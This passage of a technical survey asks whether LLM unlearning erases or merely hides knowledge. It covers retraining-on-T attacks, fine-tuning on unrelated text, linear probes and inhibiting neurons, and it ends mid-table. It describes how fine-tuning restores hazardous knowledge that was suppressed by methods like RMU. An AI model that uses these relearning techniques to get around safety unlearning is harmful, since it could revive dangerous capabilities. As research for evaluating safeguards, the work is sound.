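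The results were different on Random Birthdays, where RTT restored less than 35% of the reference accuracy after either GradDiff or the wrong-answer method, though most of the birthdays were still recoverable after RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are stored more superficially in the weights and are easier to remove. If so, the many unlearning benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then unlearn them may make a method look more thorough than it would be on pretrained knowledge. Random Birthdays also gives the masking explanation the least support of any of the datasets, even though its facts are the most certain to be independent of one another.

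### The recovery rate and chance accuracy

Deeb and Roger define the recovery rate as

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_V\big(\mathrm{RTT}(\theta_u)\big)}{\mathrm{Acc}_V\big(\mathrm{RTT}(\theta_0)\big)}$$

They also retrain the reference model because practice on $T$ can raise any model's score, for instance by making the question format familiar. Without this correction, an unlearned model can appear to know more than the reference model. When Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, their RMU model scored 68.3% on Years after retraining, compared with 63.2% for the reference model without retraining.

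But the ratio doesn't allow for guessing. Suppose a model knows a fraction $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest with chance accuracy $c$. Its accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)c$, which gives $k = (a-c)/(1-c)$. The ratio of what two models know is therefore

$$R_{\text{known}} = \frac{a_u - c}{a_0 - c}$$

where $a_u$ and $a_0$ are the accuracies of the unlearned and reference models after RTT. The table shows the difference for an illustrative reference model that scores 65% on four-option questions. These are not measured results.

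| Unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after RTT | Recovery rate | Recovery rate with chance subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 57.2% | 88% | 80.5% |
| 45% | 69% | 50% |
| 25% | 38% | 0% |

A model that recovered nothing would still have a recovery rate of 38%. Correcting for this barely changes the high recovery rates, so the main finding stands, but it changes how to read the Random Birthdays result. Deeb and Roger ran RTT on a model that had never seen the birthdays, and their best accuracy was 31.2%. Picking the best of many settings can lift a guessing model a few points above 25%. If the reference model knows nearly every birthday, a recovery rate below 35% means an accuracy below about 35%, barely above the control's 31.2%. GradDiff and the wrong-answer method had apparently removed almost everything RTT could recover.

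### Results on newer methods

Guo and colleagues confirmed the finding for the older methods. On WMDP-Deduped, where Llama 3 originally scored 65.6%, gradient ascent lowered accuracy to 29.2% and RTT raised it to 66.8%. For RMU, the figures were 29.9% and 64.9%. Their own method, KUnBR, takes the layers with the largest gradients on the forget set, puts them into a copy of the original model, and applies unlearning to them while the other layers stay frozen. Freezing the other layers is meant to keep them from masking the knowledge. The model unlearned with KUnBR scored 38.8% after RTT.

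Their "recovery" figures are the accuracy after RTT minus the accuracy before it, so they are not comparable with Deeb and Roger's. This measure makes a method that never worked look good. On Random Birthdays, negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the forget set as answers the model should disprefer, went from 71.3% to 78.3%, and KUnBR went from 36.9% to 43.9%. Both recovered 7 points, though the NPO model knew most of the birthdays throughout.

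Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, report a larger change. On the cybersecurity questions, the model scored 57.6% before unlearning. RTT raised accuracy from 28.7% to 54.6% after plain RMU, but only from 25.9% to 31.6% after a combination of three newer techniques, which steers the unlearning away from the directions in which activations vary most. The combination lowered the MMLU score by less than half a point. The 88% figure therefore describes the methods of 2024 and shouldn't be applied to unlearning in general. It is harder to tell whether the newer methods removed the facts, since accuracy would also stay low after RTT if the facts were still in the weights but more firmly suppressed.

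### Counting the missing bits

When RTT does restore accuracy, a count of bits shows why the facts must have come from the weights. A question with four equally likely answers takes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits to settle, so the 157 questions in $V$ take 314. If the facts are independent, $T$ supplies the answers to its own questions and none of these 314 bits. Fine-tuning computes the new weights $\theta'$ from the old weights, the data and some random noise, and no computation can create information about something that its inputs carry no information about:

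$$I(\theta';\,Y_V) \;\le\; I\big((U(\theta_0),\,T);\,Y_V\big)$$

Here $Y_V$ stands for all the answers in $V$. If the right-hand side is zero, the model can only guess, and it would get about 39 of the 157 questions right, with a standard deviation of about 5. The 57% score in the example above is 90 right answers, which is more than nine standard deviations higher.

For a filtered model that was never trained on these facts, the right-hand side is zero, so no learning rate, number of steps or choice of which weights to train can raise its accuracy on $V$ above chance. This is the strictest form of the missing-information explanation, and it doesn't depend on how neural networks work.

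Counting bits explains much less when the fine-tuning data contain the facts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token can carry more than 16 bits, so an ideal learner could get the answers to all 157 questions from about 20 tokens. Real prose carries far less information per token, but a shortage of bits is still unlikely to be the main reason the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues didn't catch up.

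### Facts that follow from other facts

The argument assumes that the answers are arbitrary. Many aren't. One of the events in Years is Juan Carlos I becoming king of Spain in 1975. A model that has kept the date of Franco's death, and the fact that Juan Carlos succeeded him, has every bit it needs to answer. The quantity that matters is the uncertainty left over once the model has everything else it knows:

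$$H(Y \mid T, K_{\text{retained}})$$

where $K_{\text{retained}}$ is the retained knowledge. For a random birthday this entropy is the full 2 bits per four-option question, and for a fact that follows from retained facts it is zero.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied how often this defeats unlearning. They treat a model's knowledge as a set of facts $K$ with a set of rules $\mathcal{R}$, and write $\Omega(K, \mathcal{R})$ for everything that follows from $K$ by the rules. A method deeply unlearns a fact $k$ if, after it has removed the facts $U_k$,

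$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U_k,\, \mathcal{R})$$

In their example, the fact to be unlearned is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model still knows that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, anyone can deduce the target from those two facts. The method has to remove at least one of them along with the target, then check that the target can't be deduced from other facts the model still knows.

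They invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, wrote 48 rules of kinship, and taught the facts to four models by fine-tuning. For each of 55 target facts they searched for minimal sets of facts whose removal blocks every deduction. More than half of the facts in the dataset had between 6 and 17 such sets, and blocking a single target could mean removing more than ten facts. The recall of a method is the largest share of any minimal set $U^*$ that it removed:

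$$\text{Recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U_k \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

None of the four unlearning methods reached a recall of 0.8 while keeping 80% of the other facts. The best, gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, kept 77%. Even a recall of 0.8 is lenient, because the target fact can still be deduced unless every fact in some minimal set is removed, which requires a recall of 1. Removing only the target fact was easy by comparison, and gradient ascent did it with little loss of other facts.

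Later work has tried to choose the supporting facts deliberately. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes a method that looks for the smallest set of facts that blocks every path leading to a target, then unlearns those facts. Under all five unlearning methods tested, this scored higher on effective forgetting than using more examples of the targets, but lower on nearby knowledge. That loss seems hard to avoid, since the supporting facts are often ones the developer would have liked to keep.

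In the $T$ and $V$ test, a right answer doesn't prove that a fact is still stored in the weights if the model could have deduced it from other facts. However, Wu and colleagues measured what someone could deduce from a model's remaining facts, and a model doesn't necessarily make that deduction when it answers a question. Deduction also seems unlikely to explain most of the recovery on Years, where accuracy returned almost to its original level after training on 628 other dates.

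### Fine-tuning on unrelated text

Fine-tuning on text about no particular subject is another way to keep the tested facts out of the training data. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, used RMU and LLMU to make two chat models unlearn biology or the WMDP subjects, then fine-tuned them on OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. LLMU is a form of gradient ascent that also keeps the model close to the original on retained text. The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and its fourth column counts only the questions that the unlearned model answered.

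| Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | When it answered | After OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 68.9% | 66.2% |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 39.1% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 59.4% | 72.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 71.0% | 10.8% | 29.6% | 72.0% |

These results are after 1,000 steps, but 100 steps were usually enough on the separate biology dataset that Doshi and Stickland built. Scores far below 25% show that the unlearned models often gave no usable answer. Part of the recovery therefore came from the models answering again, and the LLMU models already did well whenever they answered. The RMU models are stronger evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights. The Llama model scored close to chance on the questions it answered, and its accuracy then rose to 72%, which it couldn't have reached just by answering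 more questions.

OpenWebText must contain some biology, and Doshi and Stickland had no filtered model to compare with. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models provide part of the missing comparison, since they gained nothing from fine-tuning on WikiText.

Some of what returns in such experiments is general competence. The LLMU version of Zephyr that had unlearned biology was so damaged that its perplexity (the exponential of its loss) on ordinary web text rose from 7.9 to about two billion. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a relearning attack on a model damaged by gradient ascent raised its forget-set accuracy by 16.5 points and its accuracy on general questions from 26.3% to 54.5%. Unlearning had disabled nearly everything in that model, not just one subject. Any facts that came back without being in the relearning data must have survived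 in the weights, so such a case is evidence that the facts were still stored, but not that unlearning had selectively blocked them.

Fine-tuning on unrelated text could undo unlearning through random drift that disrupts a fragile block, but *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) suggests a more directed process. The experimenters erased one logical clause from a small network with interpretable weights, then fine-tuned it on other clauses. The weights moved almost entirely along the same line as they had during the erasure. If large models behave the same way, this would support the distance explanation, which holds only if unrelated data pushes the model in the right direction. However, the network is far simpler than a language model, so the result may not carry over.

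### Sentence form and subject

How much forgotten knowledge fine-tuning restores may depend less on the subject of the text than researchers first thought. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, reports that even barely relevant text brought back some forgotten answers, and that more relevant text brought back more. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) dispute the second finding because the BLUR datasets differed in size, so one pass over each gave the models different numbers of updates. When they gave each dataset the same number of steps and compared the best step from each, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. In the Harry Potter experiment, the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum" did about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

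They argue that the form of the sentences matters more. They tested this on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, by unlearning ten of the authors. The target questions asked for an author's full name, given a place and date of birth. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors, including their names. The other asked for the full names of different authors in the same wording as the targets. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, relearning on the questions about the same authors restored nothing, while relearning on those with the same wording brought back the forgotten names within a few updates.

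Yoon and colleagues took a model that had never been trained on the ten authors and fine-tuned it on both sets. It never produced any of the names, so neither set taught them. Most relearning studies lack this filtered-model control.

They then looked at which words the unlearning had affected. The answers repeat a stock phrase, "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. Unlearning raised the loss on the stock phrase much more than on the name. When they supplied the phrase, the model completed it with the forgotten name about 90% of the time, without any fine-tuning. To fix this, they reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning. As unlearning went on, supplying the phrase and fine-tuning on similar sentences both stopped recovering the names.

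This objection changes the masking explanation but doesn't weaken it. The names were still in the weights, but unlearning had blocked a way of phrasing the answer, which affected the subject only because every forgotten answer used that phrasing. Fine-tuning on any subject can therefore recover the names if it restores the phrasing. An evaluator who fine-tunes on relevant text in a different form and sees no recovery has not shown that the facts are gone. The results with reworded data also suggest that recovery is easy partly because forget sets are repetitive, which developers can fix.

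How far this extends beyond TOFU is less certain. With ten authors, each name is worth ten percentage points, and the model had learned them by fine-tuning. Yoon and colleagues measure the similarity of two strings by the number of single-character edits $d$ that turn one into the other:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1,s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

On the Harry Potter data this gives 0.19 for relevant text and 0.18 for filler, but the closeness of these scores may reflect the coarseness of the measure more than sentence form. They also tested a passage on enzymes from the WMDP forget set, replacing the answers with nonsense words while keeping the sentences. Training on the altered passage restored almost everything, but the passage still named one of the enzymes, so some of its subject matter remained. Deeb and Roger used plain statements for unlearning and multiple-choice questions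 for retraining, and still recovered most of the pretrained facts. Shared form evidently helps recovery a lot, but facts can also be recovered without it.

### Errors in both directions

Accuracy on $V$ can rise because the model has become better at the test's format. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports a case where relearning nearly restored the original accuracy when the score depended on the probability of the answer's letter, but hardly improved it when the model had to write out the answer. Retraining the reference model, as Deeb and Roger do, doesn't fully correct for this, because the reference model may already be good at the format. The right comparison is a filtered or retrained model that gets the same fine-tuning. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) uses this comparison for knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between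 entities, where retraining without the forgotten facts takes little compute. For large language models, retraining usually means another pretraining run.

Overlap between $T$ and $V$ is a related danger. The original WMDP had pairs of questions that asked the same thing in slightly different words, such as two about the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. A random split would often put one question from a pair in $T$ and the other in $V$. Deeb and Roger deduplicated strictly to prevent this, but most of the questions they removed were not duplicates.

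In an early version of the Random Birthdays dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and RTT recovered the unlearned information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery after GradDiff and the wrong-answer method disappeared. The reason is unclear, because a second birthday for the same name doesn't help with the first. Guo and colleagues, however, found that accuracy on Random Birthdays recovered from 23.5% to 87.2% after unlearning with plain gradient ascent. The two results may differ because of the version of the data or the strength of unlearning, but claims that fine-tuned facts are easy to remove need caution until the disagreement is resolved.

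RTT can also miss knowledge that is still in the weights. It depends on the same block hiding both $T$ and $V$, so a method that hid each fact separately could pass without removing anything. To try to create such a case, Deeb and Roger taught Llama 3 the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. They then froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half, which guaranteed that the knowledge stayed in the weights. The retain set contained other people's birthdays, so the model had to hide some dates but not others. Accuracy on the hidden dates fell to 35%, and RTT brought it back to 83%.

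*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) describes a method that at least partly prevents this kind of transfer by dividing the forget set into four folds, A to D, and unlearning them in layers. Under ordinary RMU, relearning fold D from multiple-choice questions raised accuracy to 43% on fold A and 42% on fold B. Under the layered method, accuracy reached only 25% and 27%, about what guessing would give. But relearning fold D from corpus text raised it to 33% and 42%, so at least fold B was still in the weights. An evaluator who tried only the multiple-choice questions would have concluded that both folds were gone.

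## Looking for suppressed knowledge in a model's internal activations

A relearning test reveals suppressed knowledge only if the fine-tuning happens to undo the suppression. Layered unlearning, for example, resisted relearning on one kind of data but not on another. Researchers therefore also look for the knowledge by reading the model's activations, without changing its weights.

### What a linear probe can show

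A linear probe is a classifier with a single layer of weights, which a researcher trains on the activations of a frozen model. If $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$ for the prompt $x$, the probe predicts

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \left( w_k^\top h_\ell(x) + b_k \right)$$

where each possible answer $k$ has its own weight vector $w_k$ and bias $b_k$. The researcher fits the probe on some prompts and scores it on others. High accuracy on the new prompts means that the activations contain the answer in a form that one matrix multiplication can read out. The model itself need not be using that information. Its later layers may ignore it, which is what the masking explanation claims about an unlearned model.

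An activation depends on both the weights and the prompt, so information that a probe finds there may come from either. A probe that detects whether a passage is about medicine can rely on the passage itself, since even a model with random weights preserves some information about the words in its prompt. But if a probe reads off the birth year of someone the prompt only names, the year must come from the weights. As with fine-tuning, no computation can supply an arbitrary fact that its inputs lack, so probe accuracy on such facts should be compared with guessing. For properties of the prompt, it should be compared with the accuracy of a probe on a model that never learned the subject, which may be far better than guessing. Most published work on unlearning probes properties of the prompt. It tests whether a model still has features for a subject, and is weaker evidence of whether the model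 still has the facts.

A fair test needs several controls. Probing a filtered model shows what score to expect without training on the subject. Probing a randomly initialised model with the same architecture shows how much of the score comes from the prompt alone. A shuffled-label control refits the probe after randomly reassigning the answers, for instance by giving each person someone else's birthday. The probe should then do no better than guessing on new prompts. If it does better, the same people probably appear in both the fitting prompts and the new ones, and the probe has memorised them. Accuracy on the fitting prompts isn't evidence that the model has the knowledge, because a probe on 4,096 activations can usually fit any labelling of 4,097 prompts perfectly.

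A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the information may be present in a form that a linear classifier can't read. O'Brien and colleagues say that circuit breaking aims to erase all linearly encoded information about harmful examples. A linear probe might therefore find nothing in their circuit-broken model, even though fine-tuning on Wikipedia restored its knowledge.

### The origin of the wrapper idea

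The claim that fine-tuning leaves capabilities intact under a thin wrapper comes from Jain and colleagues. They say a model has a capability if a linear readout at some layer gives the correct output for every input in the relevant domain, so a model can have a capability that it never shows in its outputs.

The main experiment used a transformer with about 3 million parameters and six blocks, trained on strings from an artificial grammar. The model learned several tasks, including counting how often the letter "a" occurs. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count "b" instead. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could find the answer by counting "a" and adding one. Models that had rarely counted "b" in pretraining tended to take this shortcut.

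After Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a new task, it no longer output the count of "a", but a probe could still read that count from its intermediate layers. The probe's accuracy also varied across blocks much as it did in the original model. When they deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the model went back to counting "a" and got worse at its new task.

The deletions are better evidence than the probe that the model had learned to count. A probe might find the count even in a model that never learned to count, because an untrained attention layer that roughly averages over the tokens already passes on how common each letter is. Deleting a handful of neurons can't teach a model to count, so the model must already have had the ability, which those neurons were suppressing.

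These results depend on fine-tuning with a low learning rate. The small set of removable neurons appeared when the learning rate was a hundredth of the pretraining rate. At a tenth of the pretraining rate, probe accuracy fell in the models that had rarely been trained to count "b".

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) addresses the same question with a stricter probe. The experimenters fine-tuned a model on sequences from a grammar after deleting some of the grammar's rules. They fitted a probe to identify a grammatical symbol from the model's activations, using only sequences built with the kept rules, and tested it on sequences in which a deleted rule produced the symbol. Since the fitting data contained no deleted rules, the probe could succeed only if the model still represented deleted and kept rules in the same way. According to the paper, behaviour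 changes quickly while the representations drift slowly. That would fit the learning-rate results of Jain and colleagues, with a wrapper forming early and further training gradually eroding what is beneath it.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Other researchers compare the activations as a whole before and after unlearning. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, combine several such measures. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which activations vary most, and they track how far these directions turn and how far the activations shift. Fisher information measures how sensitive the loss is to each weight. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two sets of activations on the same prompts. In its usual linear form it is

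$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where each row of $X$ and $Y$ holds one model's centred activations for one prompt, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It equals 1 when the two sets have the same shape up to rotation and scale.

They sort the outcomes of unlearning by two questions: whether it also damages retained knowledge, and whether relearning undoes it. With $E(\theta, \mathcal{T})$ for the score of a model on a task, the drops after unlearning and after relearning are

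$$\Delta_u(\mathcal{T}) = E(\theta_0,\mathcal{T}) - E(\theta_u,\mathcal{T}), \qquad \Delta_r(\mathcal{T}) = E(\theta_0,\mathcal{T}) - E(\theta_r,\mathcal{T})$$

where $\theta_r$ denotes the weights after relearning.

| Regime | Retained tasks after unlearning | Forgotten tasks after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, non-catastrophic | About as before | Recover |
| Reversible, catastrophic | Collapse | Recover |
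| Irreversible, catastrophic | Collapse | Stay low |
| Irreversible, non-catastrophic | About as before | Stay low |

The last regime is the goal of unlearning. Xu and colleagues found it exceptionally hard to reach and report only one case that seems to qualify. A single unlearning request usually caused reversible, non-catastrophic forgetting and left the model's representations largely intact. Long series of up to 100 requests could make a model's performance collapse on everything. Some of the collapsed models recovered fully after relearning, but others, trained with more aggressive unlearning settings, never did.

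Their explanation is that a small change to the weights near the output can ruin a model's scores while leaving the features in earlier layers intact. This would also explain why tests that barely change the weights can fail to recover the knowledge. When a model had collapsed reversibly, relearning restored the knowledge, but adversarial prompts, worked examples in the prompt, and rounding the weights to fewer bits did not.

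"Reversible" means something weaker here than in Deeb and Roger's tests, which kept the tested facts out of the fine-tuning data. For single unlearning requests, Xu and colleagues retrained the models on the whole forget set, so the models may have learned some of the material again. The forgetting was also slight in some cases. At its gentlest setting, one method lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 71.0%, and relearning raised it to about 77%.

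Intact representations are also weak evidence that a model retains particular facts. A few thousand facts may account for a tiny part of the variation in a model's activations, so CKA could stay near 1 even if the model lost all of them. Because CKA ignores rotation and scale, it can also be high for two models trained separately. A filtered model might therefore closely resemble the reference model on this measure without ever having learned the subject.

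### Neurons that lower the probability of an answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the block itself. They estimated how much each neuron contributes to the probability of a forgotten answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of that probability:

$$A_i = h_i \, \frac{\partial P_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

A neuron with a positive $A_i$ pushes the model toward the answer $y$, and one with a negative $A_i$ pushes it away. The positive contributions should shrink if unlearning erased the knowledge, and new negative contributions should appear if it hid the knowledge. Yang and colleagues used several common methods to unlearn facts about celebrities from the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They found that, for most methods, the negative contributions grew by more than the positive ones shrank, and they call the neurons responsible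 for this growth "spurious unlearning neurons".

Part of this difference could come from the measure. The gradient of a probability $P$ with respect to its own logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) is $P(1-P)$, which is about 0.01 when $P$ is 0.99 and 0.21 when $P$ is 0.3. Lowering an answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.3 therefore multiplies every neuron's contribution by about 21, if nothing else changes. The measure counts the growth in negative contributions as hiding but counts the growth in positive ones as zero, because Yang and colleagues set contradictory changes to zero. The gradient shrinks again at very low probabilities, so the size of the distortion depends on how far unlearning lowered the probability.

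This problem affects a second experiment less. Yang and colleagues added a penalty to GradDiff that discourages changes in the negative contributions, which should force the method to reduce the positive ones. After fine-tuning on a tenth of the forgotten facts, the model answered 14.8% of the rest correctly, compared with 48.1% without the penalty. New inhibiting neurons seem to cause some of the fast recovery. They can't be the whole cause, since the figure was only 18.3% with negative preference optimisation, even without such a penalty.

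### Two features on one axis

In a large model nobody knows exactly where a feature is, so it is hard to check what a block does to it. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built a model small enough to trace every contribution. It receives 16 numbers, each recording how strongly some feature is present, compresses them into four, and tries to reconstruct the original 16:

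$$h = Ex, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b)$$

Since 16 features share four dimensions, some of them overlap. In the clearest case, features A and B point in opposite directions along one axis, so $e_A = -e_B$, where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are their columns in the matrix $E$. Together they contribute $e_B(x_B - x_A)$ to the hidden vector. Removing that axis would remove both features. When Samanta and colleagues removed it, the model could no longer detect B, and its error on A more than doubled.

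Training the model to stop reporting B, with $E$ frozen, solved the problem differently. For an input that contains only B, with strength $m$, the number that enters the ReLU at B's output is

$$z_B = q_B\,m + b_B, \qquad q_B = u_B^\top e_B$$

where $u_B$ is B's row of $U$. If only A is present, the sign of the first term flips. A sufficiently negative bias $b_B$ keeps $z_B$ below zero in both cases, and the ReLU turns it into zero. B still raises $z_B$ as long as $q_B$ is positive, as it was in all 100 models they trained with this geometry.

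The numbers in the table are illustrative, with $q_B = 0.8$, a suppressed bias of $-0.9$, and a restored bias of zero.

| Input | $z_B$ when suppressed | Output when suppressed | Output with the bias restored | Output if the ReLU is replaced by an absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone, strength 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| A alone, strength 0.5 | −1.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Neither | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

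In this example, restoring one number makes the output respond to B again and to nothing else. Taking the absolute value also produces a large output when B is present, but the output is even larger when B is absent. An evaluator who tested only inputs containing B would count both changes as recovery.

The trained models behaved the same way, though less cleanly because other features interfere. Samanta and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen input with B scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Restoring the bias raised the average from 0.505 to 0.815, while taking the absolute value lowered it to 0.159. No readout can recover B perfectly, because an input with A at 0.3 and no B makes the same contribution as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3.

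This is a small example of the masking explanation, but freezing $E$ guaranteed that B would survive. When Samanta and colleagues let $E$ change at the same rate as the rest of the model, the length of B's vector shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias then had no effect, and the AUROC of a linear probe on the hidden vector fell from 0.867 to 0.511. More flexible classifiers could still detect traces of B, so the linear probe's near-chance score didn't mean that the information was gone.

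Training only the other 15 outputs, with no loss on B's output, could also weaken B, because B interferes with the features that share its space. If large models behave similarly, training on the retain set might erase some of what the forget-set objective only hides. This could happen only if unlearning updates the layers where the features form, and RMU updates only three layers.

### Models retrained without the target also pass

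These results suggest that features often survive unlearning. Surviving features should count as evidence of failed unlearning only if they are absent from a model that never trained on the target. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) included such a model among the 12 methods it tested, and that model scored almost as high as the worst of the others.

They worked with image classifiers, starting from a vision transformer pretrained on a very large image collection, ImageNet-21K. After fine-tuning it to recognise ten kinds of image, they made it forget one. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, and picked out the features specific to the forgotten class. For each test image, they moved those features in the unlearned model toward the values they had in the original model:

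$$\hat{h}_j = h_j^{\text{unl}} + \alpha\,\big(h_j^{\text{orig}} - h_j^{\text{unl}}\big)$$

with $\alpha = 10$. The rest of the unlearned model processed the result. If it now recognised the forgotten class, they concluded that unlearning had suppressed the class without deleting it. The table shows the results for five methods when the forgotten class was birds.

| Method | Accuracy on birds after unlearning | Restored at layer 8 | Restored at layer 9 | Restored at layer 10 |
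|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without birds | 0% | 95.7% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Random labels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SCRUB | 6.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SSD (damps selected weights) | 1.3% | 2.2% | 26.4% | 48.3% |
| EU-K (resets layers) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The "retraining" started from the ImageNet-21K checkpoint, which already had features for recognising birds, and training on nine other classes didn't require the model to lose them. Jang and colleagues conclude that even retraining merely suppresses the class. But retraining without the target data is the usual standard for perfect removal. If a model that meets this standard fails the test, failure doesn't prove that a method left the target data's influence in place.

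Successful restoration is ambiguous because the procedure copies in feature values that the original model computed from the same image, then amplifies the difference tenfold. Some of the evidence that the picture shows a bird therefore comes from the original model. The retrained model had no training images labelled as birds, but "bird" was its only output that no retained class used, so a strong push away from the other nine may have been enough to select it. Zero restoration is ambiguous too. If EU-K reset only layers after those that form the bird features, the model may still form those features but no longer be able to use them.

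A plain linear probe makes the comparison easier to interpret. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) trained a smaller image classifier and fitted probes on all ten classes, including the forgotten one. Accuracy on the forgotten class was 98.2% for the original model and 45.1% for a model retrained without it. Guessing would give about 10%, so the 45.1% shows that a probe can learn to recognise a class fairly well from general visual features. An unlearned model therefore matches retraining on this test if it scores 45%, but not if it scores 85%.

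In *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026), a model unlearned with a method called UNSIR had an output accuracy of 0.48%, while a linear probe on its activations reached 85.29%. The output therefore understates what the activations contain, but how much of the 85% reflects failed unlearning depends on the probe's score for a retrained model. Comparing against a retrained model can also reconcile results that seem to conflict. SCRUB appears close to retraining under the probe in *Erased, but Not Gone*, yet Jang and colleagues restored 100% of its accuracy on birds. They restored almost as much for the retrained model, so SCRUB is close to retraining on both tests.

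The same difficulty applies to language models. A filtered model that has read ordinary biology must have features for cells, proteins and infections, and a probe could probably use them to recognise text about dangerous pathogens. Finding such features in an unlearned model supports the masking explanation only to the extent that a filtered model lacks them. Jang and colleagues' retrained model is a poor guide to the size of that difference, because its pretraining included the target.

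### Invented authors in place of a filtered model

Pretraining a large model again with one subject left out is usually too expensive. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) instead compares two sets of questions within the same model. One set is about Harry Potter, and the other is about the invented authors in TOFU, whom no model could have read about in pretraining.

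Their method starts by pairing each question with a version that leaves out the identifying names. Subtracting the activations for the anonymous version from those for the original should cancel the wording and leave the model's response to the names. If the model knows the subject, these difference vectors should point in similar directions, and if it doesn't, they should scatter. One of their measures of scatter is the entropy

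$$S_2(Z) = -\log_2 \mathrm{tr}(K_Z^2), \qquad K_Z = \frac{ZZ^\top}{\mathrm{tr}(ZZ^\top)}$$

where each row of $Z$ is one difference vector. If all $M$ vectors are identical, $S_2$ is zero. If they have equal length and are at right angles to one another, it is $\log_2 M$.

In all ten models tested, the vectors for the invented authors were more scattered. The best measure, which runs from 0 to 1, differed by 0.69 on average. That figure comes from whichever layer separated the two subjects most, so the difference would probably be smaller if the layer were chosen without looking at the answers.

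But the two sets of questions differ in more than familiarity. TOFU has 20 questions per author, so the 100 that Peleg and colleagues used covered at least five unrelated people, while the Harry Potter questions share one fictional world. Difference vectors for unrelated people might scatter even if the model knew all of them well. Peleg and colleagues also found the effect for Star Wars, but they compared it with the same invented authors. Testing a filtered model, which was never trained on the books, on the same Harry Potter questions would remove this problem.

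They also tested whether scatter predicts recovery after unlearning. Across about 45 combinations of model, subject and method, models with more scattered vectors regained less knowledge when the prompt included worked examples. The rank correlation was −0.51, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation in ranks. The direction of the relationship could differ for other attacks. Scatter may partly indicate how well a method hides knowledge, but it isn't yet a reliable substitute for trying to recover that knowledge.

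Teaching a model invented facts and then unlearning them doesn't solve the problem either. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) trained a probe to recognise text that a 70-million-parameter model had memorised in pretraining, then fine-tuned the model until it had nearly memorised a new string. At six of seven depths, the probe's score for the string was exactly 0.5, as if the model had never seen it, and at the remaining depth it was 0.521. At least in this small model, fine-tuned text leaves a different trace from pretrained text. This fits Deeb and Roger's suspicion that models store fine-tuned facts more superficially, and it is a reason not to trust probes calibrated on invented facts when testing for pretrained ones.

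### Filtered and unlearned models side by side

A smaller experiment by Jain and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. They pretrained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with labelled features such as a plot twist, and included stories with twists in the training data for only some of the models. They then fine-tuned models that had been trained on twists to stop writing them, and probed the intermediate layers of all the models for the presence of a twist.

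Probe accuracy was lowest for the models pretrained without twists and highest for those pretrained with them. Fine-tuning at the lower learning rate removed no meaningful amount of this information from the suppressed models, and the higher rate removed somewhat more. The filtered models here therefore lacked information that the suppressed models kept, as the missing-machinery explanation predicts.

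They also trained the models to write twists again. The table compares the filtered model with a suppressed one that happened to start from the same level. The figures are the share of generated stories that a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 judged to have a twist.

| Model | Before training | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed after pretraining on twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
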